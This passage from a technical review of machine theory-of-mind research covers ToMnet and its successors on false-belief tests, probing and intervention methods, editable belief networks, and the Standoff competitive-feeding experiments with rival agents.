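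The agents with the smallest window also reacted most strongly to swaps right beside them. Rabinowitz and colleagues suspect this is because an agent with a 3 × 3 window may lose sight of the object after a single wrong step, while an agent with a wider view can take several steps to adjust. An agent's next action therefore doesn't always show what it has seen. For example, one agent with a 5 × 5 window hardly changed its next action when its preferred object appeared just above it, but nearly always went back for it soon afterwards.

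### Training without any swaps

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of ToMnet on the same agents in mazes where objects always stayed in place, then tested it with natural swaps. Surprisingly, its predictions showed the same pattern as before.

This tests generalisation more strictly than the food contest did, because ToMnet could not have learned from examples how agents behave after a swap. The agents were the same as before, so they had still learned in their own training that objects can move.

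Mazes without swaps still contain evidence about what agents know. An agent may walk away from its preferred object because the object is three squares off and the agent has not seen it yet, even though ToMnet's input shows where the object is. ToMnet can learn from many such cases that agents are not drawn to objects they have not seen. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that the ability to allow for false beliefs can arise just from observing competent agents that see only part of their world, and they do not attribute it to any special feature of ToMnet's design.

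The result doesn't show what ToMnet learned from these cases. It may have kept a record of what each agent had seen, or it may have learned that distant objects have little influence on an agent's next step. Distance is a good cue to visibility in these mazes because an agent's field of view has a fixed size.

### Later networks based on ToMnet

Researchers have since adapted ToMnet's design to more complicated settings. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends it to teams, using one model to predict several teammates. The model also receives a description of the observer, because teammates respond to the observer's behaviour. The network in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) predicts a partner's intentions in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It learns from labels the game supplies, such as whether the partner intends to pick up an onion.

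*ToM2Vec* (2026) describes a Sally-Anne-style test in Overcooked. The kitchen has eight cupboards whose contents are hidden until a player takes them out, so unlike in ToMnet's mazes, a player can't see an object just by standing close to it. One player leaves and can no longer observe the kitchen, so their belief about a cupboard can become false.

At Deakin University, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) repeated the swap test with their own version of ToMnet in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*. They used a world of coloured keys and doors, where an agent might see a red door, fetch the red key and return to find that the red door had swapped places with a yellow one. They compared ToMnet with a new network, Trait-ToM, in which an agent's past behaviour determines some of the prediction net's weights instead of serving as an extra input.

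They calculated how much a swap changed each agent's future positions and how much each network predicted it would change them. The table gives the correlation between the two, where 1 would mean the predicted changes rose and fell exactly in line with the true ones.

| Agent's field of view | ToMnet | Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.912 | 0.932 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.893 | 0.910 |
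| 9 × 9 | 0.850 | 0.864 |

Trait-ToM's advantage was small but statistically significant for every field of view. Both networks did best with the agents that saw least. These correlations support the original finding with different agents in a different world, although both networks had seen swaps in training. The correlations also depend partly on distance, so a network that had learned only that distant changes matter less could achieve some correlation without representing what the agent had seen.

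Nguyen and colleagues also used the predictions to guide an assistant, which could tell an agent what to do but received a penalty each time. Agents reached their goal more often with an assistant that used either network than alone, though some of this improvement may have come from the assistant's view of the whole board. Comparing the two networks is more informative because both assistants had that view. With a trained assistant, agents succeeded more often and received less help when it used Trait-ToM than when it used ToMnet, so somewhat better predictions were useful in practice.

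### A test that needs a longer memory

In ToMnet's mazes, the observer always receives the whole board. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests the Deakin group's next network, ToMMY (short for "theory of mind with memory"), in a row of three rooms where only the room the agent is in is lit. ToMMY, as the observer, sees everything in that room and nothing in the other two.

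1. The agent starts in the key room, where the observer can see where each key is.
2. It walks through a second room, which contains balls that have nothing to do with the task.
3. In the third room it finds a box, whose colour determines which key it has to fetch.
4. It heads back, and while the key room is dark, the keys may swap places.
5. It enters the key room again, and the observer has to predict where it will go.

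Suppose the box is red, the red key starts on the left and the blue key on the right, and the keys then swap. When the light comes back on, the observer sees the red key on the right, but the agent will still head left at first. To predict this, the observer has to remember where the keys started and what colour the box was, and ignore the balls it saw in between. It never sees the swap and can only infer it by comparing the key room before and after. ToMnet's original test did not require this inference because the network saw the swap happen.

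ToMnet squeezes each past episode into a short embedding, and details from long ago are easily lost. ToMMY instead stores every step of the past episodes separately, as a pair made up of a key k, which is used for looking the step up, and a value v, which holds the information to retrieve. When it needs to make a prediction, it picks the ten moments of the current episode that most resemble the present one. Each of these moments serves as a query q, and each stored step gets the weight

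w(q, k) = exp[cos(q, k)/β] / Σ_k′ exp[cos(q, k′)/β].

Here cos(q, k) measures similarity and is 1 when the lists of numbers q and k point in the same direction, k′ runs over all the stored keys, and a smaller β makes the memory more selective. With two stored steps whose similarities are 0.9 and 0.4, the first gets 99% of the weight when β = 0.1 but only 62% when β = 1. ToMMY adds up the stored values using these weights. It then weights each of the ten chosen moments a second time, by its relevance to the prediction.

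When the agent returned to the key room, ToMMY predicted its future positions more accurately than the group's version of ToMnet for all three values of γ. Nguyen and colleagues found that the moments given the most weight were mainly those in the box room and at the start in the key room, the two places where the necessary information had been visible. In one example, the first selection put a lot of weight on the irrelevant ball room, and the second weighting corrected this.

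The past episodes do not contain the current box colour or the original positions of the keys, so ToMMY's advantage in this test must come largely from how it selects moments in the current episode rather than from its store of past ones. The store was more useful in another experiment, in which past episodes revealed which colour of ball an agent preferred. ToMMY predicted these preferences better than ToMnet, even when both had trained on episodes with three rooms and the current episode had five.

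Accuracy on the false-belief test depends on remembering both the box colour and the keys, so a network that forgets either will make poor predictions. ToMMY may have done better because it remembered what the agent had seen, which key the agent was after, or both. Comparing ToMMY's errors on trials with and without a swap would help to separate these explanations, since the agent's goal matters equally in both kinds of trial but only a swap makes the agent's belief false.

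## Does such a network represent beliefs or only predict behaviour?

ToMnet's predictions after swaps that the agent could not see fit two accounts of what it learned. It may have learned that each agent acts on its own stored picture of the world, which goes out of date when objects move unseen. Such a picture is a belief in the ordinary sense. Or ToMnet may have learned that events outside an agent's field of view do not change the agent's next step. This regularity involves only distances and movements, so a network could use it without representing beliefs.

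### What training without swaps rules out

ToMnet-N, a network described in a paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), predicted agents' paths accurately in a Sally-Anne-style test. The paper attributes this accuracy mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which involved false beliefs. That explanation does not work for the original ToMnet, which made the same pattern of predictions after training in mazes where nothing ever moved. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that ToMnet had an implicit understanding that agents act on their own lasting representations of the world.

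The result does count against the simplest form of the regularity, in which only objects inside the agent's window matter. The agents have memories, so even in ordinary mazes they can go back to an object that has left their window. A network that ignored everything outside the window would predict those returns badly. To predict them well, a network has to distinguish objects the agent has passed from objects it has never been near.

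In mazes without swaps, the network can predict the agent's moves without recording where the agent saw the object, because the object is still there. The rules "the agent returns to where it saw the blue object" and "the agent returns to the blue object if it has passed it" therefore give the same predictions throughout training. Their predictions differ only after a swap, when a network that had learned the second rule would predict a move towards the object's new place.

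ToMnet's predicted actions changed little after distant swaps, which is some evidence against that rule. However, the test measured how much the predictions changed, not whether they pointed to the old place. The predictions would also change little in a network where distant objects have little influence on the next step.

A better test would compare two trials that end with the same scene. In one, the blue object moves while the agent can see it, and the agent then walks away until both the old and new places are out of view. In the other, the agent walks away before the object moves. An agent with a good memory should head for the new place if it saw the move and for the old place if it did not. A rule based only on present distances predicts the same behaviour in both trials.

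### A belief output for ToMnet

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to predict agents' beliefs directly. To obtain labels, they first added an output to each agent's LSTM for the believed positions of the four objects and the subgoal. For each item, this output gives a probability for each of the 121 squares and one for the item being absent. During the agents' training, the program compared these probabilities with the true state of the board.

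An agent trained to report the truth can still report something false, because it has to rely on what it has seen. Suppose an agent sees the blue object, walks away and steps on the subgoal when none of the four objects is in view. Since a swap happens only 10% of the time, its best estimate is that the blue object is still on its old square, with a probability of at least 90%. If a swap has just happened, the object is usually on a different square.

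ToMnet then learned to predict these reports alongside the agents' actions, from the same kind of input as before. Its error for each item was

−Σ_s b(s) log b̂(s),

where b(s) is the probability the agent reported for possibility s and b̂(s) is ToMnet's prediction of it.

ToMnet correctly predicted that agents' beliefs would change after swaps they could see and stay much the same after swaps they could not. It also predicted that agents with a 9 × 9 window would update their beliefs after more distant swaps than agents with a smaller window. Its predictions again changed too gradually at the edge of the agent's view, so it predicted some change in belief even after swaps just out of view.

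The appendix to the ToMnet paper also compares these belief predictions with those from training without swaps, and the pattern again appeared even when ToMnet had seen no swaps in training. The belief predictions are stronger evidence for a stored picture than the action predictions are, because ToMnet has to retain information from before the swap to keep its prediction on the old square. If the prediction followed the blue object to its current square, a swap at any distance would change it almost completely.

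In another version, the researchers penalised ToMnet for the amount of information in its character embedding, so that the embedding would keep only the most useful information. Two of the numbers in the embedding then represented the agent's field of view, and three others its preferred object. Blind agents and agents with a 3 × 3 window were easy to tell apart, but those with 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 windows were not. ToMnet could therefore use behaviour alone to infer roughly how far an agent sees, provided that the difference affected the agent's behaviour enough.

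### What belief labels can and cannot show

A network that accurately predicts new agents' beliefs can infer from an agent's movements what the agent has probably registered, but it may not use this information to predict actions. ToMnet's belief and action outputs branch off from shared layers, and neither feeds into the other. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that, similarly, an agent's reported beliefs do not cause its actions, because both are separate outputs of the same LSTM.

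"Machine Theory of Mind" also expresses doubt that the method would scale in its current form. ToMnet needed direct access to the agents' belief reports, whereas people get much less information about what others believe. People could learn from their own beliefs instead, though these may be a biased and noisy guide to other people's. It is also impractical to predict someone's beliefs about every aspect of a complicated world.

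In *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024), Bianco, Rigato and colleagues tried training an observer on its own beliefs. They adapted ToMnet and compared versions with and without a belief output. The belief output helped most when the agent could not yet see its target. With 15 training mazes, it raised target-prediction accuracy in that condition from 51.1% to 58.2% (chance was 25%).

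Bianco and colleagues think this improvement probably came from regularisation, with the extra task discouraging the shared layers from memorising the training examples. They did not build in any link from the predicted beliefs to the predicted targets, so the improvement does not mean that the network based its target predictions on beliefs.

Naming part of a network after beliefs is even weaker evidence that it represents them. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) used a network with three internal levels, named beliefs, desires and intentions, to predict where simulated pedestrians were going. They supplied no labels for any of the three. The full network predicted destinations better than versions with one or two levels, but the researchers acknowledge that nothing ties the levels to actual mental states.

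### Decoding and intervention

Decoding means reading information from a network's internal activity, as the linear probes did with the food competition agents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, warns that this activity can include leftover information that later layers never use. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) described cases where a probe could easily detect a property, but removing it did little harm to the network's performance.

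Intervention is a stronger test. The experimenter changes an internal variable while keeping the input the same. If the output changes to fit the new value, the network uses that variable. Povinelli and Vonk's logical problem arises because a subject's observations determine any mental state it infers from them. Intervention gets around part of this problem because it can change the inferred state without changing the observations.

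Decoding and intervention can give opposite answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at the objects' positions changed the network's answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activity at those positions, but replacing it no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that many of the features a probe relied on had little effect on the model's behaviour.

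Interventions can also mislead. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) discusses two common problems: an edit may leave some of the original information in place or disturb other information that correlates with the target. A change in the network's prediction is therefore convincing only if it is the specific change that the edited belief implies.

Rabinowitz and colleagues had already intervened coarsely by giving ToMnet another agent's mental state embedding. That embedding may also record the agent's recent route or its progress towards the subgoal, so the experiment did not isolate beliefs.

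### A network with editable beliefs

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a network whose beliefs an experimenter can edit directly. They simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 places, four in each of six categories such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of 24 beliefs, b, where bⱼ is 1 if the pedestrian believes place j is open and 0 if not. Every place is open, so every 0 is a false belief.

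For each trip, the simulator picks a category according to the pedestrian's preferences, then picks a place in that category, excluding any the pedestrian believes are closed. Suppose a pedestrian normally chooses among four food places with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the pedestrian believes the first is closed, the probabilities for the other three become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The pedestrian then takes a route close to the shortest one.

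The network receives ten of the pedestrian's other trips, five recent trips and the current trip so far. It predicts preferences, π̂, from the ten trips, and beliefs, b̂, from those ten and the five recent ones together. If a pedestrian often goes to a place but has not been there recently, that is a sign that the pedestrian believes it is closed. The network then calculates a score for each possible destination:

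scores = MLP(π̂, b̂, z_τ)

Here z_τ is a summary of the current trip, and MLP is a small network of fully connected layers. The other trips can influence the predicted destination only through the predicted preferences and beliefs, a restriction called a bottleneck. During training, the simulator supplied the correct preferences and beliefs as well as the correct destination.

The table shows how often each method picked the right one of 24 destinations. In the columns for new pedestrians, the combinations of false beliefs were also absent from training.

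| Method | Familiar pedestrians, half the trip | Familiar pedestrians, whole trip | New pedestrians, half the trip | New pedestrians, whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited places | 12.3% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Network with the current trip only | 28.0% | 44.4% | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| Network with other trips as well | 31.5% | 45.8% | 28.3% | 41.5% |
| The same, with belief and preference labels | 31.5% | 47.9% | 28.8% | 44.9% |
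| Network with labels and the bottleneck | 36.3% | 55.6% | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| Bayesian model | 34.8% | 93.1% | 39.8% | 94.2% |

The Bayesian model has an advantage because it assumes that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route. Once the whole trip is visible, that assumption is almost enough to identify the destination. The fairest comparison for the bottleneck network is the network with the same labels but no bottleneck. The bottleneck network did better in all four columns, but its advantage did not hold in a separate check with five training runs, where it averaged 19.6%, compared with 25.3% without the bottleneck. Doering and colleagues therefore emphasise that the bottleneck network's beliefs and preferences can be edited, rather than that it predicts best.

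Removing the belief part of the network changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. Pedestrians believed that at most five of the 24 places were closed, so their beliefs seldom made much difference to where they went.

The network also predicted beliefs poorly. It got 76% of them right, whereas a method that always answered "open" would get 86% right. The network did find some false beliefs, which that method never would. Its F1 score for false beliefs, which combines the share it found with how often it was right when it predicted one, was 33%.

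### Editing preferences and beliefs

Doering and colleagues first edited a pedestrian's predicted preferences halfway through a trip, leaving the predicted beliefs and the trip summary unchanged. Replacing the preferences with a hand-made set for a different category raised the probability of a destination in that category by about 34 percentage points on average. More realistic preferences, averaged from the network's own predictions, raised it by about 15 points.

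They then edited beliefs on trips to one of the pedestrian's three most preferred places. They changed the belief about the destination to "closed" and the beliefs about the other three places in its category to "open". The probability of the original destination fell by 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones.

The probability changed in the right direction, but by far too little. In the simulator, pedestrians never go to a place they believe is closed, so a network that had learned this rule would have reduced the probability to zero. One likely reason is that the network learned to predict destinations from its own belief predictions. Those were often wrong, so relying on them heavily would have made its destination predictions worse.

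The effects were also complicated in other ways:

- The other places in the category gained only about 0.6 points, so much of the lost probability went to other categories.
- For familiar pedestrians, the destination's probability fell by 2.0 points when the network had seen a quarter of the trip but by only 1.0 point at three quarters. The route so far increasingly outweighed the edited belief.
- When the researchers averaged the results for each pedestrian, so that repeated trips did not count as independent evidence, the fall was clearly significant only for new pedestrians (p = 0.0006, compared with p = 0.052 for familiar ones).

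In a separate analysis, Doering and colleagues made the same belief edit in the simulator to see where the pedestrian would go instead. After the edit, the network's top choice matched the simulator's new destination in only 6% to 9% of cases. When pedestrians believed few places were closed, the edit slightly raised the network's probability for the original destination. The edit lowered that probability by about one percentage point when the training data included pedestrians with many more false beliefs, up to 12 each.

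*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) reports clearer effects in a model of how people act in emergencies. Reversing beliefs with a probability near 0 or 1 changed the model's predicted actions considerably, while reversing those near 0.5 had very little effect. The size of the edits may explain part of this difference, since changing 0.9 to 0 is a bigger edit than changing 0.55 to 0.

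It is also debatable whether the pedestrians' belief variable represents beliefs. The pedestrians never see whether a place is open, and a 0 in the list only removes that place from their choices. A pedestrian who was temporarily tired of a café would make the same trips as one who believed it was closed. The variable counts as a belief because of its label in the simulator. In ToMnet's mazes, by contrast, what an agent believes depends on what it has seen.

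Doering and colleagues built belief variables into the network's design and trained it on labels giving their correct values. Their experiments show that a network can use an explicit belief variable to predict behaviour, at least to a small degree. They do not claim or show that a network would learn such a variable without such labels.

### Can belief variables arise without labels?

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) found a related kind of variable in networks trained without belief labels. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in a sequence produced by two simple simulated agents responding to each other. Each agent has a hidden memory state that affects what it does next.

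An ideal observer would keep a list of probabilities, η, for each agent's possible hidden states. After the agent receives input x and produces output y, the observer would update the list:

η_new ∝ T^(y|x) η_old

Each entry of the matrix T^(y|x) is the probability that the agent, on receiving x, produces y and moves from one hidden state to another. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

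Ehrlich and colleagues proved that the observer can store the probabilities for the two agents separately without losing information if the agents start out independent. This takes much less space. If each agent has three hidden states and the observer also tracks one agent's three possible actions, a joint record needs 26 numbers, while separate records need 10.

Linear probes recovered both sets of probabilities almost perfectly from the trained transformer's activity. The researchers then replaced the part of that activity that represented one agent with the values it would have had after a different sequence. The transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer would predict from the edited probabilities. The edits were less effective for some other pairs of agents.

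This shows that training on prediction alone can produce a separate variable for each agent, and that the network uses these variables. But each variable represents what the observer should believe about an agent's hidden state, not what the agent believes about the world. None of these agents had a false belief for the transformer to represent.

Researchers could apply the same method to ToMnet. They could train a probe on mazes without swaps to find where the mental state embedding records the square on which the agent last saw the blue object. They could then change that record to a different square without changing the board or the agent's past movements. If ToMnet then predicted that the agent would head for the new square, it would be using a record that works like the agent's belief about the object's location. Povinelli and Vonk could still describe that record as "where the object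 was when it was last in the agent's window", but a simple rule about distance would no longer explain the prediction.

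## Do networks trained on food competition generalise to rivals with other beliefs?

The Tartu agent competed for food, but its rival never moved and so could not act on a mistaken belief. ToMnet predicted the behaviour of mistaken agents without competing against anyone. Joel Michelson, Maithilee Kunda and colleagues at Vanderbilt University combined food competition with mistaken beliefs in Standoff, a grid world in which the subordinate chooses between two pieces of food. The rival may know where each piece is, not know, or be wrong.

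Standoff follows the three stages of Penn and Povinelli's systematic competitive feeding, so a network can train only with fully informed rivals and then face uninformed and misinformed ones. If it succeeds against them, it has learned something that generalises beyond its training situations.

### The room and the rival

The project began with a search for experiments on animals and children that would work on a grid. *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 such tasks and used competitive feeding as its detailed example. The training results come from *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024).

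The board is 8 × 8 squares. The subordinate and the rival face each other from opposite sides, with a row of five boxes between them. The boxes are closer to the rival, so if both go for the same box, the rival gets there first. Every trial has one large treat and one small treat, in different boxes.

Both competitors stay still during the baiting, which consists of four kinds of event:

- In a placement, a treat appears briefly and then disappears into a box.
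- In a swap, two boxes exchange their contents, at least one of which is a treat. The treat is briefly visible again.
- An opaque wall appears and blocks the rival's view.
- The wall disappears and the rival can see the boxes again.

The subordinate sees the wall and every placement and swap. After the last event, both competitors can move, and curtains prevent each from seeing which way the other goes. The subordinate in Standoff has to remember where both treats are, whereas the chimpanzees in the 2001 experiments could still see the fruit when they chose.

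The rival is a short program, which Michelson and colleagues call a puppet in their 2022 description of the environment. It remembers where it last saw each treat and, according to their later paper, assumes that nothing changes while the wall blocks its view. It goes to the box where it believes the large treat is or, if it has never seen the large treat, to the box where it believes the small one is. If it has seen neither, it goes to the closest box, which keeps its choice predictable.

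### How 296 event orders become 47,040 trials

Penn and Povinelli proposed at least eight scenarios. Michelson and colleagues instead listed every sequence their rules allow, with two placements and up to two swaps per trial.

Either treat can be placed first, and the rival can see both placements, neither, only the first, or only the second. That gives 2 × 4 = 8 combinations.

A single swap comes in four versions. The treats can trade places, the large one can move to an empty box, or the small one can. In the fourth version, the first treat moves before the second arrives, and the second then goes into the box that the first has just left. When there are two swaps, each of the first three versions splits in two, depending on whether the second swap goes back to the location of the first, so there are seven versions. The rival may or may not see each swap. The number of event orders is therefore

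8 + (8 × 4 × 2) + (8 × 7 × 4) = 8 + 64 + 224 = 296.

Because some of these orders contain more events than others, the researchers stretched the placements and swaps so that every sequence lasts five time steps. This produced 880 timed versions. Varying the boxes brought the total to 47,040 trials, half with a rival on the board and half without.

### Nine combinations of beliefs

The rival may have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about the location of each of the two treats, which makes nine combinations. Michelson and colleagues label each combination with a capital letter for the rival's belief about the large treat and a lowercase letter for its belief about the small one. T or t means true, F or f means false, and N or n means none. A rival labelled Tn, for example, knows where the large treat is and has never seen the small one.

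Trials without a rival get the same labels, based on what a rival would have believed if present. The nine combinations, each with and without a rival, make 18 conditions, averaging 2,613 trials each.

The table shows what the rival's rules imply for the subordinate.

| Rival's beliefs | Where the rival goes | Best choice for the subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Tt, Tf, Tn | To the large treat | Small treat |
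| Ft, Ff, Fn | To a box that the large treat has left | Large treat |
| Nt | To the small treat | Large treat |
| Nf | To a box that the small treat has left | Large treat, unless it is now in that box |
| Nn | To the closest box | Large treat, unless it is in that box |

Without a rival, the best choice is always the large treat.

By the rules Michelson and colleagues describe, only the Nf and Nn conditions have no single best treat size, although they write that most conditions have none. In each of the other seven, a network that can keep track of the treats needs only to learn "take the large one" or "take the small one", which affects how much we can conclude from its scores.

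### A rival that is wrong twice

The hardest example in the 2024 paper belongs to the Nf condition. Number the boxes from 1 to 5.

1. The wall blocks the rival's view while the large treat goes into box 2.
2. The wall disappears, and the rival sees the small treat go into box 4.
3. The wall returns, and the two treats trade places. The large treat is now in box 4 and the small one in box 2.
4. The wall disappears, and both competitors are free to move.

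The rival believes that there is only one treat, a small one in box 4. It is wrong about the number of treats and about what box 4 contains, but it will still go to box 4, which holds the large treat. The subordinate should therefore take the small treat from box 2, because the rival will reach box 4 first.

A subordinate might follow the rule "take the large treat if the rival never saw it, and otherwise take the small one". The rival never saw the large treat, so a subordinate following this rule goes to box 4 and gets nothing.

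A more careful rule is "take the large treat if the rival did not see it arrive in its current box". A behaviour reader could have used this rule in every condition of the 2001 chimpanzee experiments with one piece of fruit. The table compares the two rules in five trials that all start with the large treat in box 2 and the small one in box 4.

| Events | Rival goes to | Best choice | "Rival never saw it" | "Rival did not see it arrive" |
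|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival sees both placements | Box 2, large treat | Small | Right | Right |
| The rival sees only the small treat's placement | Box 4, small treat | Large | Right | Right |
| The rival sees both placements, then the treats trade places unseen | Box 2, small treat | Large | Wrong | Right |
| The rival sees only the small treat's placement, then that treat moves unseen to box 5 | Box 4, empty | Large | Right | Right |
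| The rival sees only the small treat's placement, then the treats trade places unseen | Box 4, large treat | Small | Wrong | Wrong |

The rival has no belief about the large treat and a false belief about the small one in both of the last two trials, yet the subordinate's best choice differs between the trials. The subordinate therefore has to work out which box the rival will go to and compare that with where the treats are now, because classifying the rival as uninformed or misinformed is not enough to choose well.

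An agent can solve all five trials with one rule. It finds the box where the rival last saw the large treat, or the small treat if the rival never saw the large one, and takes the best treat from any other box. If the rival has seen neither treat, the agent avoids the closest box. Like the rule that solves Penn and Povinelli's scenarios, this one depends only on observable facts, so the logical problem remains.

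### Choosing a box without walking to it

Standoff supports reinforcement learning, and the 2022 paper explains how to set the rewards. If there are n boxes, the large treat should be worth more than n times the small one. Suppose there are five boxes, the small treat is worth 1 and the large treat is worth 6. An agent that knows only where the small treat is can take it for a certain reward of 1, or pick a box at random and get at least 6/5 = 1.2 on average. If the large treat were worth less, an agent that had not worked out what the rival would do could do well by always taking the small one. A small penalty for opening an empty box discourages random guessing.

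The published experiments, however, used supervised learning. The network receives five time steps of 7 × 7 maps, which mark features such as the walls, the rival and the treats. The input ends when the competitors are free to move, and the network then picks one of the five boxes. It never has to move, so it cannot fail because of poor navigation, as some of the Tartu agents may have. In training, it is also given the correct box for every trial, which is more information than a reward would provide.

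The group has said little about how reinforcement learning performs on Standoff. In *Theory of Mind*, a short outline of a research programme, Michelson (2023) reports that standard algorithms learned a preliminary navigation task but that none performed consistently on the tasks meant to measure theory of mind. Michelson gives no scores, so it is unclear how badly the algorithms did or whether longer training would have helped. The group's experiments in 2024 and 2025 used supervised learning.

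### Training on every kind of rival

The 2024 experiments used a small convolutional LSTM, which, like the Tartu network, combines convolution with memory. It has no component designed to represent beliefs. Michelson and colleagues trained it on 31 different selections of trials, three times each from different random weights, and averaged the results. Each run used 5,000 batches of 256 examples.

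In the first experiment, the researchers trained networks on all the trials without a rival, all the trials with one, or both. Each network was right at least 97% of the time on the conditions it had trained on, with a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points across three runs. Guessing among the five boxes would be right 20% of the time.

A small network can therefore choose correctly in all 18 conditions, including the one with the doubly mistaken rival, but this does not show that it infers what the rival believes. The network trained on 1.28 million examples, about 27 passes through all 47,040 trials, and the main paper describes no trials held back for testing. Michelson and colleagues say they ran this experiment to check whether the network could learn the task at all, and that networks trained on the full set may have memorised rules for particular situations.

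Networks that trained on everything did best on trials without swaps and worst on trials in which the two treats swapped places and then swapped back. For networks trained without a rival, nine of the ten hardest tasks began with the treats swapping places. Those trials had no rival whose beliefs could matter, so at least some of the difficulty was in keeping track of the treats.

The researchers also tested each network on the kind of trial it had not trained on. Networks trained without a rival did well against rivals that left the large treat free, and poorly against the others. Networks always trained with a rival did poorly without one whenever the rival's absence changed the best choice. For example, removing a fully informed rival makes the large treat the best choice, but the low scores suggest that the networks often left it alone. Apparently they had learned to avoid the box that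 a rival would choose without learning to check whether a rival was present.

### Training on one condition at a time

In the second experiment, the researchers trained each network on one of the 18 conditions and tested it on the others. Every network learned its own condition well.

Most networks trained without a rival did badly in other conditions without a rival, which surprised Michelson and colleagues. In all nine of these conditions, the right answer is to take the large treat, and there is no rival whose beliefs could matter. The conditions differ only in details such as how often the treats move and when the wall goes up, so these failures are some of their best evidence that the networks learned superficial patterns.

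In the Nt condition, the large treat appears and moves only while the wall is up, whereas the small one is visible from the rival's side at some point. A network could therefore get every training trial right by learning to pick the treat that is only ever visible while the wall is up. It would then wrongly choose the small treat in the Tn condition, where the pattern is reversed. The paper does not identify the rules the networks used, so this is only one possibility.

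Networks trained on Nf, one of the conditions without a rival, did unusually well in Ft and Fn, both with and without a rival. Nf has only 1,740 trials, fewer than average, but they tend to involve more swaps and so may give better practice at keeping track of treats. Networks don't need to understand the Ft and Fn rivals to succeed against them. Both rivals leave the large treat free, so a network that ignored them completely would do well.

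Michelson and colleagues found it unclear why training on Nf with a rival gave such different results, since the sequences of swaps are identical. A likely reason is that the correct answers differ. The answer is always the large treat when there is no rival, but it is the small treat in 34.5% of trials when there is one, so the network has to learn a more complicated rule from the same sequences.

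Chance also affected what some networks learned. Networks with the same training trials differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the batches. The standard deviation between them averaged 2.65 percentage points across all tests, but it was 24 points when networks trained against Tt rivals faced Tf rivals. The small treat is the best choice against both kinds of rival, so the three networks probably differed in how well they could find it after a swap that the rival did not see.

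### The comparison with chimpanzees

Michelson and colleagues used this experiment to look for a pattern they saw in the chimpanzee results. The subordinates that Hare and colleagues tested in 2001 chose well with one piece of fruit, but not with two when the rival knew the location of only one.

The researchers similarly divided the conditions by whether the rival has the same kind of belief about both treats (Tt, Ff and Nn) or mixed beliefs (the other six). If mixed beliefs are harder to handle, networks trained on them should transfer well to the simpler conditions, and networks trained on the simpler conditions should transfer less well to the mixed ones.

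Contrary to the expected pattern, networks trained on matching beliefs and tested on mixed ones were more accurate when a rival was present, by an average of 10.2 percentage points. The standard deviation was 21.3 points, about twice the average, so the difference probably went the other way in several of the 18 pairs of conditions compared. The result is better read as a failure to find the expected pattern than as a general advantage of training on matching beliefs.

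The asymmetry is also hard to explain by beliefs. If the best treat size is fixed in both conditions of a pair, a network that had learned only which size to take would do equally well in either direction. The difference must come from Nf and Nn, where the best size varies, or from how well the networks tracked treats in unfamiliar sequences.

The comparison is weak evidence about whether networks resemble chimpanzees. The chimpanzee study measured what untrained animals did in each condition, not how training in one condition affected performance in another. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* also describes a turn-taking game in which chimpanzees did take account of what a competitor knew about each of two pieces, so the study's result with two pieces of fruit may reflect its set-up.

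### Training on one kind of rival

The third experiment comes closest to Penn and Povinelli's design. The networks trained on all the trials without a rival and all those with one kind of rival, so they had practised with every sequence of placements and swaps before the test. There were nine training sets, one for each combination of beliefs.

The set with a fully informed rival corresponds to the first two stages of the animal test. Networks trained on it did not generalise well to uninformed or misinformed rivals. More generally, networks were almost perfect against new rivals when the best treat size was similar to that in training, and scored poorly otherwise.

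Two simple rules would produce much of this pattern. A network trained with a fully informed rival could get every training trial right by taking the small treat if there is a rival and the large one otherwise. A network trained with a rival that has a false belief about the large treat could get every training trial right by always taking the large treat. The table shows how often each rule would be right against each kind of rival if the network always knew where both treats were.

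| Rival's beliefs | "Small treat if there is a rival" | "Always the large treat" |
|---|---|---|
| Tt, Tf, Tn | 100% | 0% |
| Ft, Ff, Fn, Nt | 0% | 100% |
| Nf | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| Nn | About 20% | About 80% |

Neither rule does very well in the Nf condition, which fits the finding that every network trained on other kinds of rival struggled with it. In roughly a third of Nf trials, the rival goes to the large treat by accident, as in the doubly mistaken example. Michelson and colleagues report that such accidents happen in 20% or less of trials in every other condition.

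The rule about the small treat would also succeed against Tf and Tn rivals, which know where the large treat is but are wrong or ignorant about the small one. But Michelson and colleagues say that training with fully informed rivals did not prepare networks for any condition with an uninformed or misinformed rival. If that includes Tf and Tn, these networks had learned something even narrower than the rule in the table.

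The researchers also trained networks on Tt, Ff and Nn together, with and without a rival. The rivals in training were informed, misinformed or uninformed, but each had the same kind of belief about both treats. These networks also did poorly on Nf.

### Did the networks learn only shallow patterns?

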